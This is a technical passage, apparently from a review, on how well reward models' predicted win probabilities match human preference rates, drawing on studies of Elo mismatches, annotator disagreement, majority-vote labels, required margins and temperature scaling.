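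The researchers scored different models' responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard test set. For any two models, they averaged the reward model's win probabilities over the prompts and compared the average with the win rate implied by Elo. Reward scores generally rose with Elo, with some large exceptions. The worst was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model that its developers had tuned on preference data. Its Elo rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1272, which implies that people would prefer the Gemma model's responses to GPT-4o-mini's about 42% of the time.

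Zhu and colleagues report the error as a "mismatch degree", the gap between the two win rates divided by the larger of the two models' Elo-implied win rates (here 58%). The last column below converts it back into a win rate, assuming every reward model overrated Gemma.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Average win probability for Gemma over GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.639 | 79% |
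| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.554 | 74% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 73% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b-0613 | 0.162 | 51% |
| Win rate implied by human votes | – | 42% |

If people really would prefer Gemma's responses to these prompts 42% of the time, the Skywork model's win probabilities must be off by at least 37 percentage points on average. The average error could be larger, because overestimates and underestimates on individual pairs can partly cancel when the probabilities are averaged.

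The human figure is only an estimate, because Arena users write their own prompts and the 805 test prompts may suit Gemma better or worse than theirs. Elo ratings also change over time. When the researchers repeated their work with newer ratings, the gap between the two models shrank from 57 points to 38, which raises Gemma's expected win rate to about 45%, still far below the predicted 79%.

The same Skywork model did well when comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini, where its average win probabilities were within about 3 percentage points of the rates implied by Elo. Its calibration therefore depended heavily on which model had written the responses. The researchers found that the overrated models had typically undergone preference optimisation, as Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO had. A reward model could look well calibrated on a test set with few responses from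 such models and still be badly wrong about them.

But a small mismatch does not show that a reward model is calibrated. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every prompt, favouring the first model on half of the prompts and the second on the other half. A reward model that gave the more popular response 95% would be overconfident by 25 points on every pair. Its average win probability for the first model would still be 50%, matching the human win rate.

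To correct the error, Zhu and colleagues first found a constant to add to the scores of all Gemma's responses so that the average win probability matched Elo. They relabelled about 20,000 pairs according to the adjusted scores, then trained the reward model further on the new labels. The Skywork model's mismatch degree fell from 0.639 to 0.03, an error of about 2 points. Its estimates also improved for two policies not used in the correction. The method matches the overall win rate, but each new label records only a winner, so the model is not directly trained on what share of people prefer each response in a particular pair.

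Training on real human votes corrected much less of the error. After the researchers fine-tuned the Skywork model on 55,000 Arena comparisons, its mismatch degree was still 0.459, equivalent to a predicted win rate of about 69% for Gemma. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench, another benchmark with designated answers, also fell from 69.9% to 60.4%. The researchers' explanation is that such datasets contain too few comparisons involving the models that most need correction.

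### Data for a direct test

None of these studies compares win probabilities with several people's votes on the same pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* converts human judgments from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 into vote shares that could be used for such a test. It also uses PersonalLLM, but that dataset's ten "votes" come from ten reward models, so they cannot show whether a prediction matches people's choices.

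The paper counts a tie in these vote shares as half a vote for each response, so the target is the share of people who prefer A plus half the share who call the two equal. Ties also change the noise correction given earlier, which should now be the sample variance of the votes divided by the number of votes. If all four annotators call a pair a tie, their votes don't vary and the correction is zero, but the formula for two-way votes would subtract 0.083 from the squared error.

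The paper also stores whichever response got more votes as the "chosen" one. This doesn't affect squared error, which stays the same if the responses are swapped, but it can distort a comparison of averages. Suppose people are evenly divided on every pair, four of them vote on each, and nobody calls a tie. By chance, the chosen response will receive 69% of the votes on average. A reward model that correctly predicted 50% every time would look underconfident by 19 points. Randomizing the order of the two responses before comparing the averages removes this error.

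## Do reward models recognise pairs that divide people?

Current evidence suggests that reward models mostly fail to recognise pairs that divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reward models on pairs that several people had judged. The models were about as confident on pairs that divided people as on pairs where people agreed, although they were less confident when most people called the two responses equal. The study did not compare win probabilities with vote shares, and some of the disagreement may come from people who would choose differently if asked again.

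### Two datasets with several votes per pair

The study uses MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 189 | about 1,000 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where each response had someone who significantly preferred it | 11% | 15% |
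| Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.

In MultiPref, each annotator either called a tie or chose a response and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

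A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. Two slight preferences in opposite directions don't count. A vote of three to one can count, so the right win probability for a diverging pair is not always 50%.

HelpSteer2's creators left the pairs with the most disagreement out of the first published version, so a developer who trained on that version would not have seen them. Zhang and colleagues put them back.

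*Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how the choice of annotators affects evaluation, reports that each pair in MultiPref received two votes from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs, though they ranked the six language models in the dataset identically. A two-to-two vote may therefore be a split between crowdworkers and experts, and the vote share may not match the agreement rate within either group.

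### Why people disagreed

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories for the causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset. They agreed moderately well on the exact set of causes for a pair, with a kappa just under 0.6.

| Cause | What annotators could disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
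| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to be | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | How much a mistake in a response matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to decline a request | 20% | 0% |
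| Safety | What advice is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. In HelpSteer2, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. In one response the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it imitated the server's command prompt.

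Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. The categories only partly support this. They describe differences between the responses, and the researchers inferred the annotators' reasons from those differences. A careless vote for the shorter response looks the same as a considered vote for brevity. The researchers also categorised only diverging pairs, so the percentages don't show whether differences in length or format are more common there than in pairs where people agree. The "errors" category refers to errors in the responses, but disagreements in it can still come from annotators' mistakes, such as when one annotator misses a false statement that another notices.

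### Would people repeat their choices?

If annotators often reverse their own choices, votes can be divided even when people hold the same views. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, described earlier, gives a rough idea of how often such reversals happen. People chose the same response in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons, even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantially different responses.

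That is the rate we would see if everyone leaned the same way on each pair and voted that way 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People in such a population would have no lasting differences, yet four votes would still be divided on 59% of pairs, more than the 39% that diverge in MultiPref. The comparison is loose because the repeat test was small and used different prompts, but it shows that frequent disagreement doesn't prove that people want different things.

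*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning from comparisons, gives a way to separate the two explanations. It compares how often two different people disagree about a pair with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice. If each annotator has some fixed probability of choosing A, and makes each choice independently, the result is equivalent to

disagreement between two people − disagreement within one person = 2 × variance of those probabilities across annotators

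When a pair divides people evenly, the vote share is 50% and two people disagree half of the time. This can happen if everyone always repeats their own choice, or if everyone picks at random each time. In the first case, a person asked twice never changes their answer, so the gap between disagreement across people and disagreement within one person is 50 points. In the second, a person's two answers also differ half of the time, so the gap is zero.

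This test requires several people to judge each pair and some of them to judge it twice. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have judgments from several people per pair but no repeat judgments. The memory study has repeat judgments, but only one person judged each pair because participants judged responses to their own queries.

Unreliable annotators can have a large effect. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harmfulness ratings. The majority's verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%.

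Consistent choices can also be misleading. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would repeat their choices, so their disagreement would look like a lasting difference in preference, even though clearer instructions might have removed it.

### How confident the models were

Zhang and colleagues trained separate reward models for each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained some on majority labels and others on all the votes, with each vote as its own training example. Most were Bradley–Terry models. On HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 scores directly. They tested each model on 500 held-out pairs.

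They also tested two large published reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, but only on MultiPref because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

For the Bradley–Terry models, confidence is measured by the win probability of the response the model scores higher. This is never below 50% and should fall towards 50% on evenly split pairs. For the regression models and Nemotron, confidence is measured by the difference between the two scores. In the table, an agreed preference is a pair where nobody preferred the response that the majority rejected. An agreed tie is a pair that most annotators called a tie.

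| Reward model | Tested on | Confidence, agreed preferences | Confidence, agreed ties | Accuracy | AUROC for divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | MultiPref | 67% | 58% | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| Skywork | MultiPref | 84% | 76% | 65.1% | 0.494 |
| Nemotron | MultiPref | 7.33 points | 3.48 points | 63.8% | 0.400 |
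| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Regression, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 points | 0.86 points | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Regression, all votes | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 points | 0.34 points | 67.5% | 0.481 |

Zhang and colleagues report that reward models were about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed preferences, even the models trained on all the votes. The regression model trained on majority labels is a partial exception. Its average score difference was 1.22 points on diverging pairs, about halfway between its figures for agreed ties and agreed preferences. But it was more decisive on the most divided pairs, where each response had someone who significantly preferred it, with a difference of 1.34 points.

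The last column shows how well low confidence identifies the most divided pairs. It gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model's margin is smaller on a randomly chosen pair from this group than on a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

None of the eight results is above 0.5. If the test sets contain the same share of divided pairs as the full datasets, there are about 55 in MultiPref's test set and 75 in HelpSteer2's, so chance alone would typically move each result by about 0.04. Most of the results are therefore indistinguishable from chance. Nemotron's 0.400 is low enough to suggest that the model gave larger margins to divided pairs than to agreed ones. Agreed ties could also pull the results below 0.5 if the comparison group includes them,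 because the models give ties small margins.

Learning from all the votes made the models less confident in general without helping them recognise divided pairs. On MultiPref, confidence on agreed preferences fell from 79% to 67%, while the AUROC went from 0.458 to 0.438.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they prompted a language model to compare two responses and either name a winner or declare a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73% of agreed preferences, 74% of diverging pairs and 76% of the most divided pairs, but only 43% of agreed ties. On HelpSteer2, it did so for 65% of agreed preferences, 57% of diverging pairs, 65% of the most divided pairs and 52% of agreed ties. Like the regression model, it named a winner somewhat less often for HelpSteer2's diverging pairs overall than for its agreed preferences, but not for the most divided pairs.

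The judge also favoured one side in some disputes. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

### What equal confidence implies about calibration

The confidence figures use only predictions, not people's votes, so they do not measure calibration error as ECE does. An average confidence of 75% on diverging pairs would be correct if three quarters of people preferred the model's choice on each pair.

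Equal confidence on agreed and divided pairs can be correct, because when only a few people vote on each pair, whether they agree is partly chance. In the imaginary population above, a calibrated model would give the favoured response a probability of 80% on every pair, whether the four votes were unanimous or divided.

Annotator error would therefore justify the models' failure to recognise pairs that divide people only if it were equally likely on every pair. If annotators are more likely to make mistakes or hesitate on some pairs, the agreement rate on those pairs is closer to 50%, and the win probability should be too. The correct win probability is the same whether people hold firm opposite views or are each undecided.

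People seem more likely to disagree on some pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 than on others. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a spread of scores for each response, and it reached an AUROC of 0.615 at identifying divisive pairs in MultiPref. That result would be unlikely if the text of a pair gave no clue to whether people would disagree. The single-score models missed this weak pattern.

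The accuracy column gives the share of individual votes that matched each model's choice. A calibrated model's average confidence should equal this share, so comparing the two is a rough check of average calibration. Skywork's confidence averaged 76% even on agreed ties, and 84% on agreed preferences, but its choice matched only 65% of votes. Unless the researchers counted ties as errors, Skywork was probably overconfident on MultiPref by more than ten percentage points.

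The Bradley–Terry model trained on all the MultiPref votes had a confidence of 58% on pairs that annotators agreed were ties and 67% on pairs where they agreed on a preference. Its accuracy was 65%. The model could therefore be well calibrated on average, as the Anthropic models from 2022 were, and still fail to recognise which pairs divide people.

### Evidence from other data

Few datasets would let other researchers repeat this test. *Whose Gold?* notes that preference datasets with several annotators per item rarely keep the individual labels. PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item.

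Classifiers provide some indirect evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a language model trained on majority labels to recognise hate speech. Its results suggest that this training makes a model overconfident on posts where annotators disagree about whether the language is hateful or merely offensive. The study covers one dataset and one type of model, and only hypothesises that the result extends to reward models. Each post had only three annotators, so a two-to-one vote could mean that one person misread the post.

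Image classifiers tend to be somewhat less confident about images that people label differently. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested eight classifiers on photographs of everyday objects and animals, and on faces that people had labelled by emotion. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the disagreement among annotators ranged from 0.24 to 0.55.

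On 50% of the object photographs and 34% of the faces, all eight models gave the same label while people were divided, a less favourable result that the researchers emphasise. These figures probably overstate the problem, because about 50 people labelled each object photograph and the researchers counted them as divided if even one dissented. Eight models can also choose the same label without any of them being confident in it.

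Reward models may do worse than these classifiers because people disagree for a different reason. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog is hard for both people and classifiers to label. But people can disagree about which of two answers is better even when the answers are easy to tell apart, such as when one is 356 words long and the other is 53. A reward model that has learned to favour longer answers would give that pair a large margin.

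## Why do the predicted probabilities go wrong?

The Bradley–Terry loss does not in itself make a reward model overconfident. Suppose a share q of the population prefers A to B, each vote in the training data comes from a person drawn at random, and Δ is A's score minus B's. The expected loss for the pair is

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

and its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − q. The loss is therefore lowest when the win probability equals the agreement rate, as in the earlier example with 73 votes out of 100. The best margin is log(q / (1 − q)), or logit(q) for short. An agreement rate of 70% corresponds to a margin of 0.85.

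One vote per pair is enough for this to work if the model is trained on many similar pairs. If it cannot distinguish 1,000 pairs from one another, and 700 of the votes go to A, the best common margin is again 0.85. Reward models rely on this averaging because, as Sun and colleagues point out, preference datasets usually compare each response only once.

Sun and colleagues also prove a version of the ideal case, in which the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. They assume that the Bradley–Terry formula holds, that true rewards vary smoothly with a response's embedding (the list of numbers a network uses to represent the text), and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. But the guaranteed improvement is very slow for embeddings of realistic size. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of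 comparisons, d is the length of the embedding and s describes how regular the true preferences are. With s = 4 and d = 4,096, a million times more data would lower the bound by about 1%. Real models may learn much faster than this worst case, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how much data they need.

### Margins that keep growing

Most training pairs have a single hard label, and a large network may be able to rank every pair as labeled, even where the annotator held the minority view. Once it does, multiplying every score by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Doubling a pair's margin from 1 to 2 lowers its loss from 0.31 to 0.13, and doubling it again to 4 lowers the loss to 0.02. The loss never reaches zero, so no finite set of scores minimizes it.

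*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) proves this for two losses that use graded ratings such as "slightly better". The same argument applies to plain Bradley–Terry. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models in which win probabilities converge to 1.

Margins grow slowly because the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin rises. If gradient descent adjusted a margin directly at a constant learning rate, each doubling of the number of steps would eventually add only about 0.7 to it. Developers also tend to stop training early. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 2 reward models for one pass over the data because earlier experiments had shown that longer training could lead to overfitting (*Llama 2*, 2023).

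If the model gets some training pairs wrong, the loss can have a finite minimum. Let Δ now be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's in each training pair. At the minimum, multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 cannot lower the total loss, which requires

Σ (1 − σ(Δ)) Δ = 0

Correctly ordered pairs contribute positive terms to this sum, and wrongly ordered pairs contribute negative ones. Suppose every margin has the same size and the model orders 90% of its training pairs correctly. The terms then cancel when the model gives the higher-scoring response in each pair a 90% probability of winning. If the model orders only 70% of new pairs correctly, with margins of the same size, it still predicts 90% and is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

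The balance therefore depends on accuracy on the training pairs, which can be much higher than accuracy on new ones. Training on each pair only once reduces the difference, because the model has not already learned a pair's label when it trains on that pair. Another remedy is to penalise large values. Afsharrad and colleagues penalise the thresholds that separate their rating levels, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum. Label smoothing also caps the optimal margin. But a finite scale can still be wrong, since it depends partly on the penalty strength the developer chose.

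Afsharrad and colleagues trained a plain Bradley–Terry model on HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on RewardBench. The model ordered 433 pairs wrongly. In these pairs, the margin in favour of the wrong response averaged 3.8, which gives the wrong response a 98% win probability, and some margins were as large as 20.

A calibrated model would make fewer of these errors. At a margin of 3.8, it makes about one error in 46 pairs, so it would need about 20,000 pairs to make 433 errors, and even more if the margins varied around that average. RewardBench has only about 3,000 pairs, so the model was overconfident about the designated answers. The researchers trained their models for eight passes over the data, which probably contributed. But RewardBench's pairs also differ from HelpSteer2's, and the test cannot separate the two causes.

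The researchers' method, which learns the rating thresholds along with the scores, made 282 errors with an average margin of 0.5. They describe this model as substantially better calibrated. Making fewer errors is an improvement, but the smaller margins are weaker evidence of better calibration. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry model's scores by 7.6 would have shrunk its average error margin just as much, and might have made it underconfident on the pairs it ordered correctly.

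### Majority votes and careless votes

A panel's majority favours the more popular response more often than a single person does, so a model can fit majority labels perfectly and still be overconfident about individual people. If the panel has an even number of voters, a developer may discard tied pairs, which makes the remaining majorities favour the more popular response even more often. The table shows how often each kind of majority favours a response, given that response's agreement rate.

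| Agreement rate | Majority of three | Majority of four, ties discarded | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 89% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.6% | 99% |

For a given number of votes, taking the majority multiplies the correct margin by nearly the same factor across the rates in the table. The factor is 1.5 to 1.6 for three votes and 1.9 to 2.2 for five.

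On the MultiPref pairs where people agreed on a preference, Zhang and colleagues report average confidence of 79% with majority labels and 67% with individual votes. These averages correspond roughly to margins of 1.32 and 0.71, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio on HelpSteer2 was only 1.2, although its pairs had a similar number of annotators.

One possible reason for the smaller effect is that a model that cannot tell close pairs from clear ones learns an average over both. If people are unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, as in an earlier example, a model that always scores the unanimous favourite higher will match 75% of both majority labels and individual votes. The two figures are equal because majority voting leaves rates of 50% and 100% unchanged. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed with one another more than MultiPref's did, so HelpSteer2 may have had fewer pairs at the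 intermediate rates that majority voting changes.

Carelessness has the opposite effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who sometimes judges a pair carefully and sometimes picks at random. If a share c of votes are random, the expected vote share for A is

(1 − c)q + c/2

If 20% of votes are random, a 90% preference among careful judges appears in the data as 82%. A model that predicts 82% is calibrated to the votes but underconfident about people's considered judgments.

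The two distortions can partly cancel. If 70% of careful judges prefer A and 20% of votes are random, A will get 66% of individual votes, but a majority of three votes will favour A 73% of the time. A model trained on these majority labels would come close to the careful judges' 70%.

### Discarding close calls

Developers often leave out pairs whose labels look unreliable. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and Meta trained its reward model only on pairs with the top two ratings. The Anthropic researchers and HelpSteer2's creators also left out weak preferences or disputed pairs, as described earlier.

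A reward model can do the filtering itself. In *ChARM*, a study of chatbots that play fictional characters (unrelated to CHARM), Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model on a few thousand expert judgments, then used it to sort a larger pool of unlabelled pairs. High-confidence pairs went straight into the training data. For low-confidence pairs, the researchers rewrote or replaced responses to make the contrast clearer, for example by asking a language model to make the worse response less fluent.

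How much removing evenly split pairs from the training data harms calibration depends on whether the model can distinguish them from other pairs. Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half of all pairs and 50 to 50 on the rest, and the model cannot tell the two kinds apart. It should then give the higher-scoring response a 70% chance of winning on average. If the developer removes the evenly split pairs, the model learns to predict 90% everywhere and is overconfident by 20 percentage points on average.

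If the model recognises quality well, it may learn small margins without seeing any close pairs. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. The model should score both A and B 2.2 points above C, which implies an even split between A and B. But if each response in the dataset appears in only one comparison, A and B can't both be compared with C, so the model has to infer the common scale from similar responses.

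Accuracy figures in *Llama 2* show how much the excluded pairs can differ from the rest. On Meta's own helpfulness test set, the reward model agreed with the annotator on 63.2% of pairs overall. Agreement was 80.7% for pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better", and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or unsure.

Suppose a model learned a single win probability from only the two stronger groups and applied it to every pair. It would predict between 67.5% and 80.7%, but the correct average would be 63.2%, so it would be overconfident by 4 to 17 points. Real models will probably do better because they can give similar responses somewhat smaller margins.

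### Required margins

Some developers keep the strength ratings and use them to change the loss. For Llama 2, Meta replaced the usual loss with

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

where Δ is again the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m is larger when the annotator's preference is stronger. In the larger of two versions that Meta tested, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest rating. With m = 3, a pair needs a margin of 3 to reach the loss that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model has at a margin of 0.

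The fitted win probability then no longer equals the agreement rate. The table shows the probability that minimises this loss if every vote on a pair has the same m, whichever response it favours.

| Agreement rate | Fitted win probability, m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 91% |
| 70% | 70% | 81% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99.4% |

When nearly everyone agrees, the best margin is close to logit(p) + m, where p is the agreement rate and m is the required margin. When raters are evenly split, the best margin is still 0, because the two sides' requirements cancel. Between these extremes, the model can be severely overconfident. Meta's reward model matched about 81% of the "significantly better" ratings on its test set. If it matched the same share in training and its margins on these pairs were all the same size, a required margin of 3 would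 lead it to give its preferred response a 98% probability.

Average accuracy on the helpfulness test set rose only slightly, from 62.5% without a required margin to 63.0% with the smaller margin and 62.9% with the larger. The larger margin did best on pairs with strong preferences but slightly worse than the original loss on the closest pairs. Both margins pushed the scores towards two extremes, the larger one more so. Meta's researchers recommended future work on reward calibration because reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such changes in the scores.

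*Llama 2* describes its reward models as well calibrated with human preference, based on a comparison of average reward scores with three annotators' ratings of each response's quality on a seven-point scale. This comparison doesn't test whether the predicted win probabilities are accurate, because scores can rise steadily with quality and still imply probabilities that are much too extreme.

Meta dropped the required margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the amount of data grew. This removed one source of overconfidence, but Meta still trained the Llama 3 reward model without the close pairs.

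The rating can also determine how much each vote counts. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a version from the HelpSteer2 project that multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference. The win probability that minimizes this loss is a weighted vote share. If 70 people strongly prefer A and 30 slightly prefer B, A's share is 210 out of 240, or 87.5%. If preferences are equally strong on both sides, it is still 70%. A third approach uses an assumed probability for each rating as a soft label, such as 95% for the strongest preference.

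More recent methods compute the required margin automatically. In *ChARM*, it comes from the language model inside the reward model:

M = language-model loss on the rejected response − language-model loss on the chosen response

M is high when the language model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of M, so votes for A and votes for B shift the best margin in the same direction instead of cancelling. For a given M, measured with A as the chosen response, the best margin for A over B is logit(p) + M. If people are evenly split but M is 2, the reward scores imply that 88% of people prefer A.

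The shift is easier to undo than Llama 2's because M depends only on the text and the model, so a developer could compute it for any new pair and use σ(Δ − M) as the win probability. Llama 2's m comes from a human rating, which new pairs do not have. Fang and colleagues report that their full method ranked responses 13% better than plain Bradley–Terry, but that doesn't mean its probabilities are more accurate.

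The formula for M in *ChARM* also sums the loss over all the tokens in a response. If the rejected response is 20 tokens longer and each extra token adds a loss of 2, the extra length alone raises M by 40. Averaging the loss over the tokens in each response would avoid this, and the researchers may have done so in practice.

### One score for a mixed population

If no set of scores fits the true agreement rates, the predictions will be wrong even with perfect data and training. Sun and colleagues' interpretation of the formula assumes that the spread of personal biases is the same for every pair. This assumption can fail when a population contains groups with different preferences.

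Suppose half of the population has rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The other half picks at random. In the first group, 88% prefer A to B, so the rate for the whole population is the average of 88% and 50%, or 69%. The rate for B over C is the same. To match both rates, a reward model must assign a margin of 0.80 between neighbouring responses. The margin between A and C is then 1.60, so the model predicts that 83% prefer A to C. The true figure is the average of 98% and 50%, or 74%.

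The model is therefore overconfident by 9 points on the pair it wasn't trained on, even though its predictions for the two training pairs are exactly right. Adding votes on A and C spreads the error across all three pairs without removing it. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best single-score model predicts about 65% for the neighbouring pairs, which is too low, and 78% for A over C, which is too high.

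Some populations have no consistent overall ranking. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that gives each response a single score does best by scoring all three equally, but it then predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by about 17 percentage points. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference learning, notes that a model that compares pairs directly can represent such cycles but does not provide a reward for each response.

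Thies and colleagues observed a similar loss of calibration outside language models, on two real ranking datasets, one about films and one about politics. They trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, and their probabilities were well calibrated. When they converted these probabilities into one weight per item, as a Bradley–Terry model requires, calibration became poor.

The conversion closely resembles what a reward model has to do, but the size of the effect may be different for reward models. The datasets had small, fixed sets of items, whereas a reward model scores text that wasn't in its training data. The researchers also derived the weights from the classifiers' predictions, so errors in those predictions could have affected the result.

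### Responses from a new policy

A reward model that is calibrated on its training data may be miscalibrated on responses from a new policy. Nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula moves the margin towards 0 when a response is unfamiliar. If the model has learned that detailed answers usually win, it may give a very large margin to an answer with far more detail than any it has seen.

Training a policy against the reward model makes such errors more likely, because training favours high-scoring responses, including those scored too high by mistake. Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model's scores for them vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 1.8 points above the average. The reward model will then give the top-scoring response about an 85% probability of being preferred to one with an average score, although people would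 be evenly split.

This kind of shift probably explains much of the Skywork reward model's large overestimate of a preference-tuned Gemma model's win rate, described earlier, since the reward model's average predictions for two Llama models were close to the human win rates. We cannot tell from this comparison how much of the error came from unfamiliar text and how much came from the reward model favoring features that its training data had already rewarded.

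To limit the problem, Meta repeatedly collected new comparisons of responses from the latest Llama 2 chat models, gathering about 1.4 million in 14 weekly batches. Developers who rely on public datasets often can't do this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that the responses in such datasets typically come from outdated or mismatched models, and that training on them can reduce performance.

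Using several reward models may not reveal the errors either. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that all the models in an ensemble may make the same mistakes on responses unlike their training data. If they all learned from the same comparisons that longer answers win, they will all prefer an excessively long one.

The agreement rates can also change. As Llama 2's chat models improved, annotators labeled far more pairs "negligibly better" or unsure, and fewer "significantly better", because both responses were now good. The correct win probabilities for such pairs are closer to 50%, so a reward model trained on earlier batches would be overconfident if it kept giving the new pairs margins as large as before, even if it ranked them as accurately as possible.

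## What can temperature scaling correct?

Temperature scaling divides every reward margin by the same positive number before the logistic function turns it into a win probability. It can correct margins that are all too large, or all too small, by a similar factor. If pairs that annotators agree on and pairs that divide them have margins of the same size, the model will remain equally confident about both after scaling.

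### Fitting the temperature

The developer first freezes the reward model, so that its scores no longer change. They then collect human comparisons that played no part in training, compute the margin for each pair, and choose the temperature T that minimises the log loss of

win probability = σ(margin / T)

Suppose the margin is 2 in every held-out pair, and people choose the higher-scoring response 75% of the time. Without temperature scaling, the model predicts 88%. The best temperature brings this down to 75%, which requires 2/T = ln 3, so T = 2/ln 3 ≈ 1.82. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence.

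When margins vary, one temperature usually can't match the observed rate at every size of margin. If Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the best T satisfies

Σ (1 − σ(Δ/T)) Δ = 0

Training reaches this balance on the training pairs, and temperature scaling restores it on new ones. The model in the earlier example predicted 90% but was right on only 70% of new pairs, so its best temperature is 2.6.

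The fit should use individual votes or vote shares, because fitting the temperature to majority labels calibrates the model to those labels. In Tao and colleagues' artificial example, described earlier, fitting to majority labels made calibration to individual votes worse.

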